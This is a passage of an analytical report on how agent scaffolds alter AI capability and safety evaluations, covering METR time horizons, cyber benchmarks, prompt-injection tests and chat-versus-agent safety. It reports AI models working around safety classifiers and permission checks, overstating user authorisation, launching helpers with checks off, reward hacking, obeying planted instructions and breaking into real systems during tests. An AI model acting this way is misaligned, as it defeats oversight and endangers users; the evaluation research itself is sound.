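Here h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and it averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

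To allow for chance, METR resampled its data at random many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the samples. Codex lost to Triframe in about 85 percent, which suggests that Codex was worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. In November 2025, METR had found a clearer difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model OpenAI had specialised for coding. The model's estimated horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold and under an hour in Codex, though the two sets of tasks were not identical.

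Some of the products' failures came from habits that make sense when a person is watching. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that did not print the answers.

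### Why the same product helped in one test and not in another

The result for Opus 4.5 depends heavily on which scaffold Claude Code is compared with. METR chooses a scaffold for each model by trying it on a small set of practice tasks, and it fixes spurious failures before the real test. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR therefore compared each product with a general scaffold that already suited the model. The CORE-Bench team used one scaffold, CORE-Agent, for every model so that it could compare the models. The 36-point gain it found with Claude Code therefore reflects CORE-Agent's weaknesses with Opus 4.5 as much as Claude Code's strengths.

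METR's finding is good evidence that an attacker would gain little by swapping METR's scaffold for one of these two products. It is weaker evidence about a scaffold built for a particular kind of attack. The 62.2 percent that Pimpale and colleagues quote shows what such tailoring can do. That score was another team's entry on a public leaderboard, and they note that the best entries tend to use more computing and build knowledge of the test into the scaffold, for instance with separate prompts for finding a bug, writing tests and retrying. Their own scaffold stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The difference of about 29 points therefore mixes several causes and is a poor measure of loop design. It is more useful as an estimate of what determined people can add to a simple set-up, since attackers can tailor their scaffolds too.

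Differences in tools explain an unknown part of Starace's 28-point gap. The ReAct agent navigated the web in a browser and had no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. For Opus 4.7, those two scaffolds gave almost the same benefit over ReAct, so nearly all of the gap is between scaffolds with different tools. A fair test of loop design has to compare the two planning scaffolds with each other. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0 percent as planner-then-executor and 75.2 percent as Planner-Actor-Rater, although the error ranges overlapped. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, scored only 22.6 percent as planner-then-executor, clearly less than in either of the other scaffolds. Loop design evidently can affect scores, but not always in the same direction.

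Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they think at length before acting, because pilot runs had shown unpredictable costs. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning. If so, the gap would be smaller with reasoning switched on, as people normally use the models. The 28-point gap also excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable because the model didn't cause the crashes, but the crashes mostly affected the two scaffolds with the search tool, and the remaining runs may have been easier than average.

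Faulty scoring can be as large a problem as a bad scaffold. After the switch to Claude Code, the CORE-Bench team checked the remaining failures by hand and raised the score from 78 to 95 percent. It accepted answers to eight tasks that its program had marked wrong and removed one task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The program based the variation it allowed on how much three trial runs differed, so when all three gave the same number, it allowed almost none and rejected harmless rounding differences. Nobody had noticed this problem when the best agents scored around 20 percent. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. Removing seven problematic tasks raised the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this kind of correction is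 biased, because testers who inspect only the failures can only move the score up.

The model's training may matter as well. On CORE-Bench, the effect of switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code varied greatly:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, before the grading fixes | 42% | 78% |

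The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Neither explanation fits every row, since Sonnet 4 also gained 14 points and Opus 4.1 lost points. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse in its maker's own scaffold, even though it was built for coding products. The CORE-Agent scores in the first column are a problem for safety testing because they made Opus 4.1 appear more capable than its successor. A developer that kept the scaffold fixed and retested only when a new model scored higher than the last would have missed the improvement.

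### A low cyber score that did not last

In 2024, a new scaffold reversed a cybersecurity test result. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a public set of tests, had found that language models were poor at exploiting faults in programs. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown security flaws, thought the tests had not let the models work as human researchers do, so it built a scaffold called Naptime. Naptime gave the model a tool for browsing the code, a debugger to watch the program run, a place to run Python scripts, and room to reason. It also checked automatically whether an attack had worked.

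According to Google's *Project Naptime* (2024), the best score on buffer-overflow tests, in which an attacker writes past the end of a program's allotted memory, rose from 0.05 to 1.00. On harder memory-corruption tests it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. The test programs were small and artificial, and Naptime also allowed several separate attempts at each problem, so the scores are weak evidence about attacks on well-defended software. But they are enough to refute the claim that the models lacked the ability to do these tests. The lower scores came from models without a debugger or a way to learn from failure, both of which any serious attacker would have.

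Pimpale and colleagues noticed the same weakness in the evidence on Cybench, another set of cybersecurity challenges. Their forecasts there for January 2026 were 55 percent for low-effort agents and 66 percent for high-effort agents, a gap of 11 points, compared with 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. They thought that far less effort had gone into improving results on Cybench than on SWE-bench, where software companies compete for places on the leaderboard, so they did not conclude from the smaller gap that scaffolds matter less for hacking.

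An attacker can also get better results from an agent by spending more on tokens. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), UK AISI researchers tested agents on simulated networks, including one that required a 32-step attack on a company. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and performance had not levelled off. This takes no technical skill, so a test with a small token budget can underestimate what even an unskilled attacker could do.

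METR, by contrast, found little benefit from larger token budgets. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens per task barely changed its estimated horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had 32 million and gained only modestly after the first 5 million. The tasks probably explain the difference. More tokens are of little use once an agent has solved a three-hour programming problem or settled on a wrong answer, whereas an intruder in a large network always has another machine to examine. A budget that is ample for one set of tasks may therefore be far too small for another, so testers need to check where scores level off on the dangerous tasks themselves.

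### Whether better models need less help

If developers now train models to do much of what scaffolds used to do, as the harness study mentioned earlier suggests, the gap between scaffolds should shrink as models improve. Starace predicted this before running the experiment but found no reliable trend. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs that crashed because of the connection fault.

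| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among the three Claude models, ordered from smallest to most capable, the prediction held on the easier questions and failed on the harder ones. One likely reason is that a strong model gets most easy questions right in any scaffold. Opus 4.7 scored 83 percent with ReAct on the easier level, so another scaffold could have added at most 17 points. There was more room for improvement on questions near the limit of the model's ability. Dangerous-capability tests are meant to use questions near that limit, so the second column is more relevant.

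The smallest numbers deserve little weight. Noise alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores, even if the scaffolds were equally good, so GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points could be mostly chance. The unequal tools also affect this comparison and may have handicapped some models more than others. METR's work gives some support to the opposite view, since Opus 4.5 gained nothing from a much more elaborate scaffold on long tasks. Together, the results rule out a general assumption that a developer could apply to a new model without testing it, such as "a model this capable needs no margin for better scaffolds".

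### Predicting an agent's score from a chat score

Agent tests are slow. A time-horizon measurement, for example, usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, because it runs about 1,000 attempts, looks for signs of cheating and repairs broken tasks. A developer could save time if it could predict the result from tests of the chat model.

Pimpale and colleagues tried this with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' replies to the same message. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a model's rating into its expected score on a test. Scores on this curve rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100 percent. They checked the method on 38 models by fitting the curve to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The predictions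 were typically off by about 8 percentage points.

That is respectable, but the check used question sets and instruction-following tests, not agent tasks. The method has a more basic problem with agents. A curve predicts only one score from a model's chat rating, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and 62.2 percent in another. Pimpale and colleagues therefore fitted separate curves for low and high effort. They forecast that the best agents in January 2026 would score 54 percent with a simple scaffold and 87 percent with the best ones. *Frontier Lag* quotes a published score of 80.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. That is somewhat below the high forecast and far above the low one, so a developer who planned around the low forecast would have badly underestimated the model.

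Rankings may carry over better than scores. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the models' order fairly stable. The reversal of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench is an exception. But a threshold is an absolute level, so a ranking can't show whether a model has reached it.

Readers of published research often can't make even a rough adjustment, because they don't know which configuration produced the score. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Only 21.2 percent of the full texts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. The typical paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times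 the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 on a general capability index. In papers that gave the date of their tests, the lag was about a third as large, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Small handicaps of this kind can add up to a large loss. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of nine set-up choices that each reduce a model's performance by 10 percent. If the losses were independent, the model would retain 0.9^9, or 39 percent, of its performance. Real losses are not independent, since a longer budget can make up for a clumsy scaffold, and a missing tool can make every other improvement useless. Still, a single low score from an old model with no tools and no reasoning is very weak evidence about what a current agent can't do.

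### When the tool does the dangerous part

The scaffold improvements described so far help a model use what it knows, but some tools carry out the task themselves. Suppose testers ask an agent to break into a practice server and give it a program that scans for known weaknesses and launches the matching attack. The model enters the server's address, the program breaks in, and the testers record a success. It seems wrong to call this the model's capability, since anyone who could type the address would also have succeeded. But the score is correct for the configuration tested, and an attacker with the same program could get the same result.

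Testers can measure how much the model contributed by giving the tool to a person, or to a much weaker model, and running the test again. Suppose a novice with the tool succeeds 5 percent of the time, the model without the tool 10 percent, and the model with the tool 70 percent. Replacing the novice with the model raises the success rate by 65 percentage points, and giving the model the tool raises it by 60. These gains add up to more than 70 points because most of the successes needed both the model and the tool, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

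Each decision calls for only one of these comparisons, so a developer doesn't have to divide the gain between the model and the tool. If the tool is already public and the developer is deciding whether to release the model, the relevant number is the 65 points the model adds. If the model is public and a company is deciding whether to connect it to a restricted tool, the relevant number is the 60 points the tool adds. Had the novice succeeded 68 percent of the time with the tool alone, releasing the model would have added only 2 points, and the tool would have been the more urgent concern.

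The same reasoning determines which tools belong in a worst-case test. An attacker's best score, S(b) in the earlier notation, covers every tool the attacker can get. Leaving out a free hacking program because "the model didn't really do it" would make the score too low. Including an expensive automated laboratory would make it too high for a lone amateur, though perhaps not for a state. Naptime's debugger clearly belongs in the test, since attackers already have debuggers. It only shows what is happening in memory, so the model still had to work out the attack.

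The hardest case is a tool that doesn't exist yet. A model that can operate specialist software well will look harmless in today's tests if it has no dangerous software to use. If someone later publishes a program that designs toxins, the model's score could jump without any change to its weights or its loop. A developer can check for this in advance by testing how well the model runs comparable harmless tools. If it runs them well, its low score on the dangerous task depends on the dangerous tool remaining unavailable, which the developer usually can't control.

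### What a change of scaffold could do to a verdict

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much a risk assessment can depend on the choice of scaffold. METR assessed whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on their own outside human control. From the measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, it extrapolated past progress under pessimistic assumptions to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered anything below about 20 hours too little for either danger, and concluded that the risk was low.

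If another scaffold had doubled the model's horizon, the same projection would have given nearly 27 hours, outside the range METR considered safe. METR thought such a large effect unlikely. It had tried two alternatives, which both seemed worse, and OpenAI had said it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR accepted this without verifying it. The verdict also rested on METR's finding that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tests, which a better scaffold would also have had to overcome.

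The tests were nearing the limit of what they could measure. In the same report, METR considered a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any agent had achieved on each task. Its horizon would have been only about 10 hours, or about 15 and a half without the tasks that seemed broken, so the test could hardly have measured a much more capable agent. Within months, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours on a larger set of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called for tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days, and objected that METR's regular results leave out Claude Code and Codex.

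With an interval that wide, one scaffold could double the agent's horizon without the difference being statistically significant. A finding of "no significant difference" can therefore result from the test's imprecision as much as from similarity between the scaffolds, and it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

METR responded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) by adding tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's original plot, the horizon doubled every four months. At that pace, a scaffold that doubled a model's horizon would match about four months of progress, so a developer that tested with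 a scaffold giving half the horizon of the best available one would understate the model's abilities by about four months of progress.

Models did worse on the new report's tasks that no program can mark, such as judging the quality of philosophical arguments or designing a useful test of AI. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America. That may not be much reassurance to a developer worried about automated research, because failures on such tasks are hard to interpret. If an attack program fails, testers can repair the scaffold and see at once whether the next attempt works. Each attempt to improve a scaffold for producing research ideas needs another expert judgement, so testers can try far fewer scaffolds before they conclude that the model lacks the ability.

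## From chat to agent: whether safe behaviour carries over

The scaffold also affects how a model behaves. Suppose a chat model refuses almost every harmful request and rarely misleads anyone, and its developer then connects the same weights to a terminal and an email account. Experiments give little support for assuming that the agent will behave as well as the chat model did. Some scaffolds barely change a model's behaviour while others change it a great deal, and the same scaffold can make one model behave worse and another better.

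### Why the same weights can behave differently

Apart from chance, a model's output depends on its weights and on the text it reads. Let r(x) be the probability that the model does something harmful after reading a text of kind x, which includes the system prompt, the conversation and anything the tools have returned. A scaffold leaves r unchanged but alters which texts the model reads. If f(x, c) is the share of texts of kind x in configuration c, the rate of harmful behaviour in that configuration is

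P(c) = Σ f(x, c) · r(x), added up over every kind of text x

A chat test measures a model's behaviour only on the kinds of text that turn up in chat. An agent also reads error logs, other people's emails and the record of its own earlier steps. Suppose a model behaves perfectly except when a safeguard blocks its task, and then works around the safeguard one time in ten. If that situation arises in one chat in 10,000 and one agent job in 20, the model misbehaves in one chat in 100,000 and one agent job in 200. The agent's rate is 500 times the chat rate, although the weights are the same.

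Some bad behaviour can't occur in chat, because a model that only answers questions has no permission checks to get around. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. Even a test of the agent could easily miss behaviour this rare.

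When testing for dangerous capabilities, a developer can sometimes test only the strongest configuration of a model and infer that the others would also fail any task it fails. This doesn't work for safe behaviour, because configurations have no fixed order from worst to best behaved.

### When safety training covers mainly chat

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals in examples, and the model then has to generalise to requests it hasn't seen. If nearly all the examples are conversations, the model may not refuse at step 30 of a job in which the harmful aim is spread across a web page, a file and a half-written program. An early warning came in 2024 from AgentHarm, a test in which Andriushchenko and colleagues gave agents openly malicious tasks. Leading models were unexpectedly compliant, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026).

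In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a more direct comparison between chat and agent work. They studied models that had learned to "reward hack", which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task. Learning to do this had led to wider misalignment. Ordinary safety training, which rewards the replies people prefer, then produced good behaviour in chat, but the misalignment persisted in agent tasks. Gringras concludes that safety tests using chat-like prompts can miss this misalignment.

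This is a worse problem for testers than a model that misbehaves everywhere, because the training removed the misbehaviour that a chat test could detect but left the model misaligned. Suppose that, after such training, 95 percent of well-behaved agents would pass a chat test, and so would 90 percent of misaligned ones. A developer who initially put the chance of misalignment at 10 percent should lower it only to about 9.5 percent after a pass, so the chat test provides little evidence about the agent.

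The models in this experiment had already learned to cheat, so the result shows that chat and agent behaviour can differ, but not how often they do in ordinary products. In the UK AISI study *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reported some misalignment from reward hacking outside Anthropic's production training. That supports the claim that cheating can lead to other misbehaviour, which is a separate question from whether chat training then hides it.

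### Knowing that an action is dangerous and taking it anyway

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that understands a danger will avoid it. They used 328 records of agents taking risky actions with simulated tools. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help freeing up space, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered.

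The researchers turned each record into three tests. First they described the situation and the action in general terms and asked the model whether the action was risky. Then they showed it the full record and asked the same question. Finally they put the model in the agent's place, just before the risky step, and let it continue. Models recognised the risk in over 98 percent of the general descriptions and in 78.2 percent of the full records. As agents, they acted safely only 13.3 percent of the time on average, and the best model did so 25.6 percent of the time.

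Two features of the design exaggerate the gap. Every record contained a risk, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have passed the first two tests. The researchers also chose situations where agents had already gone wrong, so the 13.3 percent figure does not estimate how often agents act safely in ordinary use. Still, models clearly can call an action dangerous when asked and then take that action during a task. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because safety training is done mostly in conversation. The models dated from 2023 to early 2025, and the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in the more capable ones.

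Changing the scaffold closed much of the gap. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised GPT-4o's rate of safe action from 9.1 to 53.6 percent. Instead using a second copy of the model as a reviewer, which criticised each proposed action with the help of a general description of the situation, raised the rate to 72.3 percent. The model already had the necessary knowledge, and the scaffold affected whether it used it. A developer that reports the 72.3 percent is therefore reporting on the model and the reviewer together, and a customer who builds an agent without the reviewer shouldn't expect the same result.

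Small details of the tools, such as their names, can matter as much. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same task, and explicitly warns it about the consequences of using the harmful one. The safe tool keeps returning errors while pressure on the agent increases, for instance from a deadline or a shortage of resources. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8 percent for choosing the harmful tool when that tool's name mentioned forcing a "privilege escalation", which means gaining access rights one shouldn't have. The score rose to 59.3 percent when the tools had harmless-sounding names, although the tools did the same things and the warnings were identical.

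Because the safe tool never worked, the agent could only cause harm or leave the task unfinished. The scores therefore describe how agents behave when they have no safe way to finish a task, not how they behave in ordinary use. The effect of the names is harder to dismiss, since the safe tool failed in both versions. It suggests that o4-mini was responding partly to alarming words. Real software seldom labels its dangerous functions so clearly, so a test that does will make an agent look more careful than it is.

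### The same questions with and without a scaffold

None of these experiments isolates the scaffold across a range of models. Gringras tried to do that by putting the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The questions came from four existing safety tests:

- BBQ checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about a short passage.
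- TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.
- A set combined from XSTest and OR-Bench checks that the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that only sound harmful.
- A sycophancy test describes a user with strong opinions, asks the model for its view, and counts how often it resists choosing the answer the user would like.

One scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the question's text. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into parts, answered them in separate calls, and combined the results in a final call.

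When asked directly, the models gave safe answers 75.9 percent of the time. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat rates within 2 points of each other as equivalent, and the margins of error for both scaffolds fell inside that range. The drops are probably real, but too small to matter on average. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

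Much of this fall came from lost information rather than from the model becoming less safe. Three of the four tests are multiple choice. When map-reduce split up a question, the calls that handled the parts almost never received the answer options, and only the final call received the whole question. Gringras repeated 200 of the questions with the options restored to every call. This recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss for four of the five models tested. Missing options are only part of the explanation, because restoring them recovered none of the loss for Llama 4, and the restored version also changed the wording of the prompts.

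Removing the answer options from a question changed models' scores even without a scaffold. Gringras put 220 questions to five models both as multiple choice and as open questions. The open form raised scores by 19.6 points for resisting sycophancy, 5.7 for TruthfulQA and 4.8 for BBQ, but lowered them by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model with options, at 57.1 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic without them, at 75.0 percent. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and another model marked the open ones, so some of the difference may come from the marking. Either way, users rarely give agents tasks with lettered answers, so a multiple-choice score is only an indirect measure of how an agent will behave.

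### What an average hides

The results for individual models show that a developer can't test its model only in chat and assume the result holds under ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold, even though both had a near-zero effect overall. The table gives each model's rate of safe answers when asked directly and the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

| Model | Asked directly | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy test only |
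|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | No usable data |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |

Gringras's finding of equivalence is correct for the average of the six models over four tests. But under both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold, the scores of three of the six models changed by more than 2 points, the largest difference Gringras treated as equivalent.

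The last column is the extreme case. Map-reduce changed the sycophancy score by only about +0.4 points on average, but Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. The standard deviation of the five changes is about 13 points, so a developer with a sixth model could expect a change of roughly that size, and the average would not help predict its direction. Asking the five models thousands more questions would make the average more precise but would not reduce the differences between the models.

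Gringras found a partial explanation in how the models split up questions. Opus 4.6's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions about half the time, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. Across all the models, sycophantic answers were more common when the sub-questions mentioned these things (74.6 percent) than when they didn't (60.3 percent). This is only a correlation, and nobody predicted it beforehand.

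Averages within a single test can mislead too. Under map-reduce, scores on the XSTest and OR-Bench questions rose by 8.4 points, partly because of fewer refusals of harmless requests. But Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 94.4 percent to 83.2 percent. Someone worried about misuse could miss that drop by looking only at the overall score.

Gringras found that the choice of scaffold accounted for only 0.5 percent of the variation in the results, compared with 15.1 percent for the choice of test. The 0.5 percent figure measures the scaffolds' average effects, in which gains for some models cancel losses for others, so a scaffold may still make a large difference to a particular model.

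The study measured bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and unnecessary refusals as stand-ins for safety in general. Gringras did not test whether a scaffold affects how a model handles weapons, hacking or deception, so the 7.3 points can't be carried over to those risks. The agents were also very simple. In about three quarters of the ReAct runs, the model never used a tool and answered in a single call, much as it would have in chat. ReAct's near-zero effect is therefore poor evidence about an agent that works for hours on a real computer. Gringras also built much of the testing software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without that model, the average loss caused by map-reduce falls to 5.6 points.

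### Which text the agent obeys

An agent that reads other people's files and messages can come across instructions planted by an attacker, even if the user who set the task is innocent. This is called prompt injection. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents resist it in 128 simulated jobs. In each, the agent had a legitimate task and came across a planted instruction, for instance in a setup guide, an email or its own stored memory. The researchers ran 14 pairings of model and scaffold three times each, and the attack succeeded in between 12.6 and 80.9 percent of runs.

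Four of the models ran in all three scaffolds, which are publicly available agent programs. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. The model completed the user's task in over 90 percent of runs in both scaffolds, so it wasn't safer in Nanobot simply by doing less. The safest choice of model also depends on the scaffold. A company that compared the four models in OpenClaw would pick MiniMax M3, but in Nanobot attacks succeeded less than half as often against GLM-5.2 as against MiniMax M3.

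These effects are far larger than those of ReAct and the critic in Gringras's experiment, probably because the scaffolds supplied information that affected the agents' decisions. Gringras's questions contained everything the models needed to answer them. In HarnessRisk, the agent's decision often depended on what the scaffold showed it about where a piece of text came from, what the user had authorised and which tools were available. For example, GLM-5.2 handed over newly changed passwords or keys in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues caution that single cases like this don't establish the cause. The scaffolds differ in many ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

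Attacks worked best while the agent was setting up connections, access keys and security settings. An agent doing this work has permission to change these settings, so a planted instruction to weaken one looks like part of the job. Even a well-written chat test about computer security wouldn't reproduce that situation.

Newer models also recognised risks without always avoiding them. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 flagged a specific danger in 92.2 percent of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7 percent. At least 46.9 percent of runs therefore contained both a warning and a successful attack. GPT-5.4 classified what happened in each run. In a sample, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded matched fixed checks about 90 percent of the time. Errors at that rate could shift individual figures by several points but couldn't produce a fourfold difference.

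An agent could ignore every instruction planted in a stranger's email and still do whatever a malicious user asks. A developer therefore needs to test both resistance to planted instructions and refusal of malicious users, in each scaffold it intends to sell.

### Several agents at once

Many products now divide a job among several copies of a model, as the map-reduce and multi-agent scaffolds do on a small scale. Each copy reads messages from the others as well as from people and tools, so its input includes kinds of text that a test of a single agent leaves out.

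A copy that sees only its own part of a job may not notice that the whole job is harmful. Trajectory Labs' testers exploited a similar weakness when they split an attack into innocent-looking pieces for Fable 5.1. Gringras predicts that scaffolds that break up tasks will have the same effect without anyone intending it, but hasn't tested this on dangerous requests.

Safety instructions can get lost in the same way. In Gringras's map-reduce scaffold, every call to the copies doing the work included words from the original system prompt. In a small pilot of another design, in which the model decides how many helpers to call, the scaffold replaced the system prompt and none of it reached the helpers. A developer whose chat model behaves well because of its system prompt can't assume that the prompt will reach the helpers.

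Adding a reviewer doesn't reliably fix this, because reviewers can overcorrect. The critic in the multi-agent scaffold was told to look for bias, among other faults. On BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. To test whether the extra calls or the instructions caused the drop, Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With neutral instructions, no model's BBQ score moved by more than 4 points. With instructions to hunt aggressively for bias, all six models' scores fell, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). But aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, Llama 4's by 18.7 points.

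The number of agents therefore mattered less than the developer's instructions to them. This makes testing harder because customers write their own instructions. A developer can test a few likely teams of agents before release, but a customer who changes the reviewer's instructions creates a configuration that nobody has tested.

### When a verdict has to cover every setting

Anthropic's recent releases show that chat results predict agent results poorly. In September, Anthropic tested the model behind Mythos 5.1 and found that in chat it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. But as an agent that writes code or operates a computer, it refused malicious requests about as often as they did.

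Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, showed roughly the reverse. In chat, it behaved broadly like its predecessor, Opus 5. As an agent, without the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic evaluated and helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often. The model may have become more willing to help with security work in general, rather than worse at telling good requests from bad ones, which would explain both results. Customers may see more refusals than in these tests because of the additional safeguards, but those safeguards would not apply to someone who stole the weights.

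The same model had the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits set for it. But staying within limits and refusing malicious users are separate behaviours, so the audit alone would mislead a reader about refusals. As an agent, the model did not refuse more than its predecessors.

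A developer still has to give one rating of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. In the September system card, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Testers had designed these tests to measure what the models could do, but got some evidence of how they tend to behave when Claude models that were supposed to attack practice targets got into real systems.

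Anthropic was right to let the incidents affect the overall assessment of its models, even though they came from one configuration, an agent instructed to hack, and most customers will never run anything like it. If the earlier tests missed this behaviour in one setting, they could have missed other behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which set out the new rating, assesses two kinds of hidden misalignment separately. It rates severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims more cautiously that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect". The difference follows from the arithmetic at the start of this section. Almost any test will reveal the misalignment if r(x) is high for nearly every kind of text,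 but if r(x) is high for only a few kinds, a tester has to happen upon one of them.

After the incidents, Anthropic extended its behavioural tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledged that the tests still had limits. Opus 5.5 earned its record scores on these wider tests, and Anthropic left the rating at "low".

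## How frameworks and laws choose the configuration to test

Leading developers mostly decide for themselves which versions of a model to test. Each publishes a safety framework, which sets out when the company will assess a model for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Laws in the European Union and California now add duties, but neither requires developers to test a particular set-up. Five documents contain most of the rules.

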